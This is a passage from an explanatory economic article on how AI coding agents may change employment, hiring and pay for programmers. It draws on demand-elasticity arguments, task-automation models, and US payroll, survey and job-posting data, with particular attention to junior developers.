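The elasticity can also fall over time. Bessen describes how this happened to cloth, steel and cars in the 19th and 20th centuries. Machines took over most of the labour in weaving, and the price of cloth dropped so much that people bought far more of it and textile employment grew for over a century. By the middle of the 20th century, people had plenty of clothes and textiles had many other uses, so lower prices no longer raised sales much and further automation cut jobs.

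In the formula, if the elasticity is 1.5 during one 30% productivity gain and 0.5 during the next, employment ends where it began. A third 30% gain at an elasticity of 0.5 would cut employment by 12%. Programmers today cannot tell from their industry's record whether its growth will continue, just as textile workers in 1900 could not have learned from theirs that growth would end.

Bessen thinks growth in demand for programmers is not close to ending. Programmers have adopted many new tools since 2003, including automated testing and cloud computing. Output per developer rose by 150% between 2003 and 2025, but total output rose even faster, so the number of developers grew. He finds it hard to see why a further 50% gain from AI would reduce it.

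Programmer employment could fall if productivity rises faster than customers find uses for the extra software. From 2003 to 2022, output per developer grew 3.9% a year, a rate at which a 50% gain takes about eleven years. If AI delivers that gain in two or three years, customers will have much less time to find those uses. Bessen writes that employment could also fall if customers stop wanting new or improved software, or if firms learn to produce it without human labour.

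### When AI takes over whole tasks

Coding agents increasingly complete whole tasks, so their effect on jobs depends partly on how much they cost compared with the programmers they replace. Suppose agents take over a third of the work on each product. If they cost as much as the programmers they replace, software gets no cheaper, customers buy no more of it, and a third of the jobs disappear. If the agents are free, the price of software falls by a third, and at a demand elasticity of 1.5 employment rises by 22%. At that elasticity, employment stays the same if agents cost about 29% as much as the labour they replace. AI that is only slightly cheaper than people is therefore worse for programmers than AI that is much cheaper, as long as people still do the rest of the work.

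*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI workers apply for jobs alongside people. At an elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points, although the simple formula would predict more jobs. Firms do not grow enough to place all the AI applicants in new positions, so they use the rest instead of people. At an elasticity of 4, unemployment rises by only 0.7 points, and at 8 the effect is indistinguishable from zero. AI does about a third of the work in every case. Even at 1.5, most of the lost jobs come from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. These results depend on the model's assumptions, but they show how far the break-even elasticity can rise when AI fills positions itself.

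Firms may also give AI tasks that people do better, if those tasks fall between others that AI does. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps in which AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as one chain. For example, an agent that has written some code and is about to run the tests might as well write the description of the change too, because handing that step to a person would take too long to justify a slightly better description. The gain from automation then depends on how many steps AI can do and whether they are next to one another. In the paper's data, AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring ones.

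### Why the remaining tasks can become more valuable

Automating part of a job can also make the worker more valuable. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) builds on an idea from the economist Michael Kremer, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If the qualities of the separate tasks that go into a product multiply, one badly done task can ruin the whole product. When AI takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others, and each improvement there makes the rest of the work more valuable.

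Suppose a programmer divides 40 hours a week equally among five tasks: specifying, designing, coding, testing and releasing. The quality of each task rises in proportion to the time she spends on it. AI then does some of the tasks exactly as well as she used to.

| Tasks AI does | Hours she spends on each remaining task | Value of her output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 13.3 | 4.6 |
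| 3 | 20 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 40 | 5 |

If AI does the coding as well as she would, each of the other four tasks gets 25% better, and the value of her output rises by a factor of 1.25⁴, or about 2.4. Amdahl's law would give a gain of only 25%, because it assumes she uses the saved time to make more of the same product. In this example the value of her output would rise even if AI's coding were less than half as good as hers. The numbers are certainly too high, since nobody's specification keeps getting better in proportion to the hours spent on it. But the direction is plausible, and this effect is why Gans and Goldfarb think that exposure indices, which add up the share of a job's tasks that AI could do, overstate the number of jobs AI will replace.

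Higher value per programmer raises wages, but whether it raises employment still depends on demand. The model also implies that AI could replace a programmer abruptly. In the table, handing over the fourth task alone lowers the value of her output, so a firm would stop at three. But if AI costs less than about a twenty-eighth of her salary per task, it is cheaper to automate all five at once and make many ordinary products without her, assuming that customers would accept six ordinary products in place of one very good one. Gans and Goldfarb argue more generally that automation can come in jumps even when AI improves smoothly. A reader of Imas's article concluded that office workers will become more and more valuable and then suddenly lose that value.

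Imas thinks jobs with few tasks are most at risk. A firm that spends $10 million to automate the last task in a job no longer has to pay anyone to do that job, but if it spends the same amount to automate one of twenty tasks, it still needs every worker. Imas therefore worries more about truck drivers than about management consultants. Programming involves many tasks, which protects programmers for now, but they become more vulnerable with each task that agents take over.

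### Fewer experts or more beginners

AI can also change who is qualified to be a programmer. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two American jobs that computers transformed between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks lost mainly simple tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and kept those that needed specialised knowledge. Fewer people could do the remaining work, so the number of accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour after inflation. Inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks, such as computing prices, and kept counting and stocking. More people could do that work, so the number of inventory clerks rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

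The same pattern held across the 303 occupations in the study. Separately, occupations that lost tasks overall tended to shrink. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the explanation for the accounting clerks may instead be that firms needed a limited amount of bookkeeping. Their model rules this out by assuming that demand for each occupation's work has an elasticity above one, but we don't know whether that is true of software.

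If writing code is the simpler part of a programmer's job, AI will leave the harder parts. Programmers will then be better paid, but there will be fewer of them, because the job will involve fewer tasks and require more expertise. If writing code was instead the main barrier to entry, many more people could become programmers, at lower pay.

The history of the occupation favours the first possibility. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has long counted programmers, who mostly write code to someone else's design, separately from software engineers, who also decide what to build and are responsible for the result. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the number of programmers has been shrinking, and they earn much less than software engineers. Research on other technologies also supports this possibility. Bessen, Denk and Meng (2022) argue in *The Remainder Effect* that automation raises the return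 to skill on the tasks that remain. If employers required more skill, juniors would also find it harder to get a first job.

### Software that its users build

The output effect raises demand for programmers only if programmers make the extra software. Crane and Soto point out that people in other occupations may start using AI to code. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 1.5, the amount of software rises by 48% and programmers' employment by 14%. If non-programmers made more than about an eighth of all the software, programmers' employment would fall. But software that nobody would have paid for, such as a teacher's seating planner, does not reduce demand for programmers.

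Some customers are already building software instead of buying it. *The Customer Is the Builder* cites a McKinsey survey of 1,719 respondents in May and June 2026, in which 32% said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the functions itself with coding agents. The survey did not measure how much spending this replaced, and the national accounts show no shift from buying to building. Purchased packaged software rose from 46.3% of US software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while software that firms built for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. However, the accounts value in-house software by what firms pay their developers, so they would not count extra software that the same staff built with agents.

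Coding agents clearly reduce the cost of writing the first version of a program. But a customer who builds software instead of buying it also has to check it, move data into it, host it, maintain it and bear the cost if it fails. A buyer pays for the subscription and for connecting the product to other systems, but shares the development cost with thousands of other customers. Simple tools such as screen recorders are therefore easier to replace than a payroll system. The Craft suite, an open-source attempt to use AI to copy Photoshop, Excel and ten other products, reached 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days. The typical application in the suite is 50% ready for real work, according to the project's own roadmaps.

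Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that amateurs will take over from professional programmers. They note that people expected the programming languages FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL to let non-programmers write software, which never happened because the hard part was judgement, not syntax. They distinguish "vibe coding", in which someone accepts an agent's work without reviewing it, from "agentic engineering", in which an engineer supervises the agent and is responsible for the result. In one dataset they cite, vibe-coded changes introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of human-written ones. The developers in that dataset had volunteered to log their sessions, so the figure may not apply widely.

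Unlike COBOL, an agent can write, test and repair a program on request, and it can give a lawyer with no programming skill something that works. Contractors probably have the most to lose when customers build their own software. Crane and Soto find that about 40% of American coders work in computer systems design and related services, an industry that includes much contract software development.

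### Will people keep the remaining tasks?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has already sped up most of the execution, so even instant and perfect coding would change little. People still have to decide what to build and answer for the result, and both require understanding the system. As AI learns to make some decisions, they expect people to move on to harder ones, because a decision that every competitor can delegate no longer gives a firm an advantage. They also think supervising agents takes a lot of effort, and report that it leaves Simon Willison mentally exhausted by 11 a.m. If agents can't replace engineers and customers want much more software as it gets cheaper, firms will need more engineers.

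Others expect agents to take over these tasks too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that a significant share of entry-level jobs might disappear, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note. The strongest evidence for this view is how fast agents have improved. METR measures the length of tasks that the best agents complete half of the time, based on how long the tasks take skilled people. *The Customer Is the Builder* calculates that this length has doubled about every 129 days since 2023. It was four minutes for GPT-4 and about 17 hours for a model released in April 2026, although at an 80% success rate the later model managed only about three hours. Completing a benchmark task is easier than deciding what a customer needs, but a task that takes a person hours includes some planning and checking as well as writing code.

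The work of checking code is also less safe from automation than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. The company that set out to double its pull requests already merges nearly a third of them without human review, and has seen no sudden drop in quality. Deciding what to build looks safer, because it depends on information about customers and budgets that an agent lacks unless somebody provides it.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that society can use laws and norms to keep people accountable even if AI becomes capable of working alone. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting. The comparison supports their claim that people will stay in charge, but one crane operator does work that once took many labourers. A law can require someone to be responsible for a bank's payment system without limiting how many such systems one person may be responsible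 for. If each engineer can supervise ten times as much software, customers must want ten times as much software for the number of engineers to stay the same.

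## Total employment and job openings for programmers

The number of programmers in the United States is still growing, but much more slowly than before 2022. Employers now hire fewer than half as many software engineers as they did at the 2022 peak. Job openings have partly recovered from a low in the spring of 2025. The measured size of these changes depends on who counts as a programmer.

### Ten occupations that involve coding

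Crane and Soto defined "coders" by skill instead of job title. They used O*NET, a US government database that rates the importance of programming to each occupation from 1 to 5, and kept the ten occupations that scored above 2.76. These made up 3.7% of American jobs in 2022, or about 5.7 million people. Software developers and a category called "computer scientists and web developers" make up 70% of the group, which also includes database administrators, physicists and people who program machine tools.

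O*NET has no programming score for software developers, and its list of their tasks barely mentions code. Crane and Soto added developers to their group of programming occupations after finding that many said in a Census survey that they write code.

According to one analysis of the government's monthly household survey, coder employment grew by 4.9% a year before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and by about 1% a year afterwards. In industries where coders make up more than a tenth of the workforce, growth fell from 6.1% a year to roughly zero. In all other industries, it fell from 3.9% to 1.9%.

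### Separating the occupation from its industries

Coder employment may be weak only because coders work in industries that had a bad few years. To check, Crane and Soto built a benchmark that shows how coder employment would have changed if it had grown at the same rate as other employment in each industry. Suppose 60 of 100 coders work for software companies and 40 for banks. Over a year, the number of other staff falls by 5% at the software companies and rises by 5% at the banks. The benchmark falls from 100 to 99 (60 × 0.95 + 40 × 1.05). If only 96 coders remain, the industries account for one of the four lost jobs, and something specific to coders accounts for the other three.

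Relative to this benchmark, coder employment has grown about 3.2 percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT's release than before it. The gap became wide only in mid-2024. Occupations with little exposure to AI showed no clear slowdown of this kind. Without the slowdown among coders, there would be about 500,000 more coding jobs, but Crane and Soto do not conclude that AI eliminated that many. Many of the people who would have held those jobs found other work, some of it in jobs that now involve coding.

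The method assumes that a slump or boom in an industry leaves its mix of jobs unchanged. Crane and Soto tested it on older cases such as bank tellers, whose numbers stayed flat for decades after cash machines arrived. The benchmark shows that the number of tellers would have multiplied if they had kept their share of bank staff, so the machines replaced tellers' work.

The 3.2-point estimate is uncertain for two reasons. First, when Crane and Soto made their group of coders a quarter larger or smaller, nearly all the estimates stayed negative, but about half were no longer statistically significant. Second, the benchmark looks too high. Their results with and without it imply that, in coder-intensive industries, the benchmark still grew by nearly 6% a year after ChatGPT, less than three points slower than before. But payroll figures in the same paper show total employment in such industries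 slowing by about five points, from growth of about 4% a year to a fall of 1%. The payroll totals include coders and cover a slightly different list of industries, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. If the payroll figures are right, weak industries account for more of the slowdown than the paper estimates. The slowdown itself is well established, but it is less certain how much of it is specific to coders.

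In computer systems design, the contracting industry that employs about 40% of coders (33% in one of Crane and Soto's tables), employment grew by 3.3% a year before the pandemic and shrank by 1.3% a year after ChatGPT's release, according to the payroll figures. Some of that fall may come from banks, retailers and hospitals buying less outside help, which would not appear in their own headcounts.

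### "Computer programmers" and "software developers"

Most of the conflicting headlines about programmer employment exist because official statistics count computer programmers, who mainly write code, separately from software developers, who also design the software. According to *AI and Entry-Level Jobs* (Laurent, 2026), the number of programmers fell 27.5% between 2023 and 2025, while the number of developers fell 0.3%.

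Programmers are a much smaller group than software developers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), a survey of employers, counted 92,230 programmers and 1,687,890 software developers in May 2025. If programmers were about 6% of the two groups combined, as that survey suggests, a 27.5% fall among programmers and a 0.3% fall among developers would reduce the total by only about 2%. In the household survey, programmers were about 17% of the two groups in 2022, which would make the combined fall about 5%.

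The household survey implies roughly 450,000 programmers in 2022, several times as many as employers report. The surveys differ this much because the line between programmers and software engineers is blurred. Employers classify their own staff in the employer survey, while government analysts assign occupations in the household survey from the titles and duties that people report. A company that renames its programmers "software engineers" can also move them from the shrinking category to the stable one without changing their work.

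The number of programmers was falling long before AI could write code. A table from the New Mexico Department of Workforce Solutions gives a national total of 394,230 around 2008. By May 2024 the total had fallen to 109,870, or by about 8% a year, according to *Computer Programmers salary*, a web page that reproduces the official data. It then fell 16%, to 92,230, by May 2025. That is about twice the earlier rate, as we would expect if AI had sped up the decline, but one year's change in a small and poorly defined category is weak evidence.

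The official count of developers also reflects changes slowly, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics combines three years of surveys. Its May 2025 figures include responses from as far back as November 2022. Coding agents came into wide use only in 2025, so a stable number of developers in these data is weak evidence about their effect.

### Official projections

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes ten-year projections for each occupation. The three most recent editions give these changes in employment:

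| Period | Software developers | Computer programmers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–33 | +17.9% | −9.6% |
| 2024–34 | +16% | −6% |
| 2025–35 | +10% | −7.3% |

The oldest pair of figures comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). The middle pair comes from O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* and the BLS profile of programmers. In the newest pair, the figure for developers comes from the BLS's *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, and the figure for programmers comes from Wagedex's *Software Developers*, which republishes official data.

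The forecast for new developer jobs over the decade fell from 267,600 to 174,700 in one year. The new forecast is for 10% growth, still well above the 3.5% that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects for all jobs in *Employment Projections* (2026), partly because the Bureau thinks that AI systems, robotics and security will need more software. That is about 1% a year, close to the recent pace that Crane and Soto found for coders. Official forecasters therefore expect growth to stay about as slow as it is now, rather than a collapse or a return to the boom.

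The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 106,100 openings a year for developers and software testers, but only about 18,500 of them are new jobs. The rest come from workers retiring or changing occupation. The monthly job statistics use "openings" in a different sense.

### Pay

Crane and Soto found no break in coders' average pay in 2022, though a sharp fall in demand might be expected to reduce it. They conclude that the main effect has been on the number of coders. The median software developer earned $135,980 in May 2025, compared with $50,980 for all workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

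But average pay can rise even when demand falls. A team with two juniors earning $90,000 each and eight seniors earning $150,000 each has an average salary of $138,000. If the juniors leave and nobody replaces them, the average rises by 9% without anyone getting a raise.

Computer programmers have done worse than developers. Their median pay rose 16.0% between 2019 and 2025, to $100,390, while pay in the typical occupation rose 24.5%, according to Wagedex. The slower growth fits weak demand for people who only write code, but it would also appear if the best-paid programmers had become "developers".

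### Job postings

US job postings for software developers rose by almost 15% between late February 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Code, and June 2026, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed. Postings for all jobs fell by 7% over the same period. Even so, software postings were still 27.5% below their level just before the pandemic, while postings for all jobs were back at about their pre-pandemic level.

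The recovery has continued since. Software postings averaged 79.4 in October 2026 on the same index, where February 2020 is 100, according to Boot.dev's *Learning to Code in 2026* (2026). Boot.dev sells programming courses, so it benefits from good news about programmers' jobs, but it takes these numbers from Indeed.

| Compared with | Software postings in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| The 2022 peak (233.8) | 66% lower |
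| February 2020 (100) | 21% lower |
| The low in May 2025 (61.1) | 30% higher |

All three comparisons are correct, so journalists can report a collapse or a boom depending on the starting date they choose. The 2022 peak is the least useful starting point, because firms were hiring at a rate they could not sustain, and postings had begun to fall before ChatGPT appeared.

The new postings are for a different mix of jobs than the old ones. Senior roles account for 71% of the increase between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title account for 37%, with some jobs in both groups. Some of the rebound is therefore demand for people who build or use AI systems. The AI laboratories are too small to affect national employment much. Crane and Soto estimate that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together employed fewer than 15,000 people, and that even AI groups at all companies combined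 would account for less than 2% of American coders.

### Openings that do not become hires

Data from technology companies are less encouraging. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) uses figures from TrueUp, which tracks openings at over 9,000 technology companies worldwide. Open engineering roles grew by 29% in 2024 and 15% in 2025, but by only 2.5% in the year to November 2026, and there were fewer in November than in March.

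The difference from Indeed is probably due to coverage, since Indeed's data include job advertisements from every kind of American employer, such as banks, hospitals and manufacturers. Crane and Soto also found that coder employment held up better outside the industries that employ the most coders. Demand may be moving from technology companies to firms in other industries, although neither set of postings shows this directly.

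Rachitsky's hiring data came from Live Data Technologies, which follows the careers of 124 million professionals. US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers between May 2025 and April 2026, and hiring has fallen every year since its 2022 peak of 239,000. From January 2024, engineering openings rose by 44% while hires fell by 17%.

Rachitsky infers that good engineers are getting harder to recruit. If TrueUp's openings and Live Data's hires covered the same firms, the average opening would now take about 73% longer to fill (1.44 ÷ 0.83). One employer quoted by The Pragmatic Engineer received about 1,000 applications a day, of which perhaps two were relevant, and recruited through personal contacts instead. In such a market, a company can struggle to fill a job while qualified people get no reply. But TrueUp's openings are worldwide and Live Data's hires are American, so part of the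 gap could come from companies hiring more engineers abroad.

Hiring is weak in most occupations. LinkedIn's hiring rate for US software engineers in December 2025 was 0.93 of its 2016 average, almost the same as the 0.94 for all jobs, according to Boot.dev. SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) puts hiring in the technology sector at 75% of its pre-pandemic level, but finds that at the largest companies engineering has held up better than design, product or marketing. Rachitsky, however, found that openings for product managers have grown faster than those for engineers since the start of 2023 (56% against 43%). We would expect this if faster coding makes deciding what to build the scarcer skill.

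Employment can hold steady while hiring halves only if far fewer people leave their jobs. Programmers who have jobs are therefore fairly safe, but finding one is much harder than it was in 2022.

### Outside the United States

Less data is available for other countries. Indeed Hiring Lab reports that software's share of all job postings has been rising in most of the large developed economies it studied, with Germany and France as the exceptions. It finds the rise more consistent in English-speaking countries. A share can rise because other postings fall, so this doesn't show that the number of software jobs is growing.

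Hiring across all occupations was 26% below its January 2019 level in the European Union and 24% below in the United Kingdom, according to PPC Land's *LinkedIn data shows EU hiring at 26% below 2019*. LinkedIn found that jobs more exposed to AI were not declining faster than others. A fall in programmer hiring in Germany or Britain is therefore a sign of AI's effect only if it is larger than the fall in other occupations.

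### How AI would show up in each series

If AI had no effect, programmers' employment would follow that of their industries and the wider labour market, and would not necessarily keep growing at its 2010s pace. Comparing it with those trends is therefore more informative than comparing it with its own past growth.

| Series | If AI cut demand | If AI raised demand | If AI did nothing | What happened |
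|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coders compared with other staff in their industries | Falls | Rises | Steady | Fell behind, mostly from mid-2024 |
| Software postings compared with all postings | Falls | Rises | Steady | Fell sharply after 2022, rising since 2025 |
| Hiring of engineers compared with all hiring | Falls | Rises | Steady | Fell further from the 2021 peak, then level with all jobs by late 2025 |
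| Coders' pay compared with other jobs | Slows | Speeds up | Keeps pace | No break in coders' own pay |

Employment data give the best evidence that AI has reduced demand for programmers, while recent job postings give the best evidence that it has increased demand. AI could have had both effects if firms hired less when they expected it to replace programmers, then found that they wanted more software once agents made it cheaper. The pattern could also come from a pandemic hiring boom followed by a correction and a return to normal. Crane and Soto note that coder employment is still fairly close to its 2016–2019 trend. Indeed Hiring Lab found that the occupations most exposed to AI lost the most postings between 2022 and 2026 and have generally regained the most in the past year, but occupations whose postings fall furthest often recover fastest whatever the cause.

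If the extra postings are real vacancies, hires should rise next, and coders should stop falling behind their colleagues. The available figures are too old to show whether this has begun. LinkedIn's hiring rate for engineers ends in December 2025 and Live Data's count ends in April 2026, before Indeed's software index rose from 72.5 in June to 79.4 in October.

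## Junior roles and the training of future senior engineers

The fall in hiring since 2022 hurts people looking for their first job most, because most software engineers with jobs have kept them. Economists call a technological change seniority-biased if it lowers demand for junior workers relative to senior ones. The term adapts "skill-biased", which describes technologies such as computers that raised demand for educated workers relative to less educated workers.

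Junior employment has fallen in the jobs where AI is most useful, but it would be puzzling if AI were biased toward senior workers, because novices often gain the most from it in experiments. The weakest customer-support workers improved most with an AI assistant, and Garicano (2025), an economist at the London School of Economics, lists similar results in other jobs. GPT-4 raised the performance of below-median management consultants by 43%. People who wrote with ChatGPT worked 40% faster and 18% better, and most of the gain went to the less skilled. If AI makes juniors nearly as good as seniors, who cost more, juniors should become more attractive to hire.

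### The 19% gap in payroll records

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025; revised August 2026). The paper uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million American workers. Its sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. The paper ranks occupations by how far a language model could take over their tasks and splits them into five groups.

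Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

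The 19% is the gap in employment between two groups of jobs, so it overstates how many young people ended up without work. In November 2022, 57 of every 100 young workers in the sample were in the more exposed occupations. If three of those 57 had instead found work in the less exposed occupations, employment would be 5% lower in the first group and 7% higher in the second, a gap of 11%, although the same number of young people would have jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often workers switch between the groups, but some graduates who would once have started in a more exposed job may now start in a less exposed one.

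Firms mostly adjusted by hiring less. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and this drop was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in those with little exposure, so layoffs can't explain the gap in employment. The declines in young workers' employment are concentrated in occupations where people mostly have AI do tasks for them. There is no such decline where people mainly use it to learn, check or improve their own work.

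These figures cover all exposed occupations, including bookkeepers and receptionists, so they aren't an estimate for programmers. Employment of young software developers fell, but the estimate for all 22–25-year-olds hardly changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations. Young developers' base pay rose somewhat faster than older developers' after ChatGPT's release, though the difference later shrank. Their pay may have risen faster because firms mainly stopped hiring lower-paid juniors, which raises the average pay of those who remain.

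One of the three main weaknesses that Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge in the evidence is that the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrinks from 18% to 9% when they control for the share of workers with a degree. If AI is best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, this control removes part of AI's effect. But if graduates had a bad few years for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, the smaller figure is closer to the truth.

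Young workers' employment in the most and least exposed occupations was also diverging before ChatGPT. Relative to the least exposed occupations, employment in the most exposed rose sharply during the pandemic, fell back to roughly its 2018–19 position by late 2022, and has since dropped about 17 points below it.

The third weakness is that the gap is much smaller in national data. From 2022 to 2024 it was 13 points in the payroll sample but 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, where it was not statistically different from zero. However, the two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services (23 points against 21), where many programmers work. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) also reports that estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring have become more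 sensitive to how the calculation is set up.

### Government records and other countries

Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, used government records linking employers to their staff to compare combinations of industry and state. In the fifth of these combinations most exposed to AI, employment of 22–24-year-olds fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. It held steady in less exposed industries. The records don't identify occupations, so she can't separate a bank's programmers from its tellers.

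She also found that the hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but this overstates the recovery in the number of young people hired, because firms now employ fewer of them. A firm that had 100 young employees and hired 30 a year had a hiring rate of 30%. If it now has 88 and hires 26, the rate is back to about 30%, but it hires four fewer people a year.

Evidence from other countries is mixed. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) cites a Swedish study by Lodefalk and colleagues, which found that employment of 22–25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI fell by about 5.5% relative to less exposed occupations at the same employers. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, with no clear fall in total headcount.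 Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to a November 2026 article from Head Topics. Young Canadians also lost ground in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a weak job market for young workers in general.

### Firms that adopt AI and firms that don't

An occupation can be highly exposed even if many of its employers don't use AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger therefore compared firms, in a study last revised in May 2026. Their data, from LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements, covered about 281,000 US firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had ever advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. These adopters made up 3.7% of the firms but had 16% of the jobs.

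Junior employment followed the same path in both groups from 2015 to 2022, then fell at the adopters. After six quarters it was about 9% lower there than at the other firms. Senior employment at the adopters kept growing faster than elsewhere, as it had since 2015. Hosseini and Lichtinger also lined firms up by the date of their first such advertisement. In that analysis, junior employment began to fall about two quarters after the advertisement and was down 8% after eight quarters.

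Adopters hired about four fewer juniors per quarter than if they had followed the trend at other firms. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe this as a fall of about 80%, relative to an average of 5.06 junior hires per quarter. But that average seems to cover all firms, and adopters are about five times as large as the rest. The paper's descriptive figures imply that adopters hired about 15 juniors per quarter, so the fall is closer to 25%. A fall of that size also fits the 9% drop in employment better, because losing 80% of new juniors for two years would have shrunk the junior workforce far more.

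The adopters averaged 546 employees, against 108 for the other firms, and over half were in information or professional services. Hosseini and Lichtinger control for how juniors and seniors fared in each industry, but adopters may differ from other firms in ways the data don't show. Firms whose staff use AI without the firm posting such an advertisement count as non-adopters, which probably makes the measured difference too small. The data end before most developers had coding agents. Junior employment began to fall in early 2023, when AI could do much less of a junior's job than it can now, so Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms may have stopped hiring for roles they expected to automate.

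### How AI can help juniors and still reduce demand for them

An experiment usually gives everyone the same task and measures how much AI helps. It therefore can't show what happens when AI takes the task away altogether. Hosseini and Lichtinger resolve the puzzle with a model in which a firm orders its tasks from simple to complex. Juniors do the simple ones, seniors do the complex ones, and AI changes the demand for juniors in three ways:

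- **Displacement.** AI takes over the simplest tasks, which juniors used to do.
- **Productivity.** Juniors get through the remaining tasks faster, so the firm needs fewer of them for the same output.
- **Reallocation.** Because AI helps juniors more than seniors, juniors take over some tasks that seniors used to do.

Suppose a product requires 20 tasks, each of which keeps one person busy. Ten juniors do the simpler half and ten seniors do the rest. AI takes over three junior tasks and makes juniors 25% faster at the other seven, which now need 5.6 people. One senior task passes to a junior, who does it full time with AI's help. The firm now needs nine seniors and 6.6 juniors, about a third fewer juniors than before, even though each remaining junior is more productive.

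In the model, the amount of junior labour needed for each remaining task is multiplied by

ρ(1 + δ)^(σ−1)

Here δ is the productivity gain from AI, 0.25 in the example. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is zero if a product needs a fixed amount of each task, as in the example. The factor ρ is at most 1 and reflects the fall in the firm's costs. When σ is zero, ρ is 1 and the formula gives 1/1.25, or 0.8. If σ is at most 1, the productivity effect reduces demand for juniors, so only reallocation can offset the loss.

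Hosseini and Lichtinger tested this by using a language model to identify the tasks mentioned in job advertisements from 1,000 firms. At adopting firms, tasks that AI can do became less common in advertisements for juniors, but not in those for seniors. The decline for juniors is only marginally significant. They found no sign that senior tasks were moving into junior jobs.

The model holds the firm's total output fixed, so it leaves out the extra work that cheaper products might bring. In the example, the firm would need ten juniors again if its output grew by about 52%. The model is therefore better at explaining why juniors lose relative to seniors than at predicting how many juniors the industry will employ.

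### Openings for junior developers

The most direct evidence on programmers comes from job advertisements. *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026) compares US software developer openings that required up to three years' experience with those that required four or more. In the year after ChatGPT's release, junior openings fell by 14–15% relative to senior ones. Junior openings in software also fell 11–13% more than in other computing occupations, after adjusting for the trend in senior openings. There was no such break in mechanical engineering, where AI can do less of the work.

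Employers also raised the average experience requirement from 5.30 to 5.64 years between the third quarters of 2022 and 2023. Almost all of the increase came from higher requirements for the same job titles, and only 0.01 years came from a change in the mix of titles.

The two findings partly measure the same thing. Suppose 50 of 100 openings are junior, and employers raise the requirement for four of those from three years of experience to four. There are now 46 junior openings and 54 senior ones, so junior openings have fallen by 15% relative to senior ones, although no job has disappeared. The effect on a new graduate is much the same as if the four jobs had disappeared, because she can't easily get them either way. But part of the fall in junior openings may come from employers being choosier. Westby and colleagues note that employers tend to raise their requirements when the labour market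 is weak, as it was for programmers in 2023.

The junior openings that remained put more weight on problem solving, attention to detail and communication. The evidence on communication is weak, because the estimate depends on extending an earlier downward trend to zero. Junior openings that asked for AI skills also fell, by 46%, from 1,915 a month in October 2022 to 1,029 in October 2024. (The paper gives 86.1%, because it divides the drop by the later number.) Senior openings that asked for AI skills fell by 9%.

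Junior openings may no longer be shrinking, even though senior roles made up most of the recent rebound in openings. Suppose total postings rose from 100 to 119, about as much as Indeed's index did, and 60 of the original 100 were senior. If senior roles made up 71% of the increase, as Indeed found, senior postings would have risen by 22% and all others by 14%. Junior applicants would then have more openings than in 2025, but a smaller share of the total.

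### Prospects for computer science graduates

At the adopting firms in Hosseini and Lichtinger's study, junior employment fell by 9%, while junior hiring fell by about a quarter. The fall in hiring matters more to graduates looking for a first job.

In *The AI Becker problem*, a 2025 Silicon Continent article, Garicano cites New York Fed data showing that unemployment had risen by 30% since the pandemic among recent graduates in all subjects, against 18% among all workers. He also quotes a report of a technology executive whose company no longer hired software engineers below a middle grade that usually takes three to seven years to reach. The hiring report is a single anecdote, and Garicano calls his evidence that AI is responsible weak.

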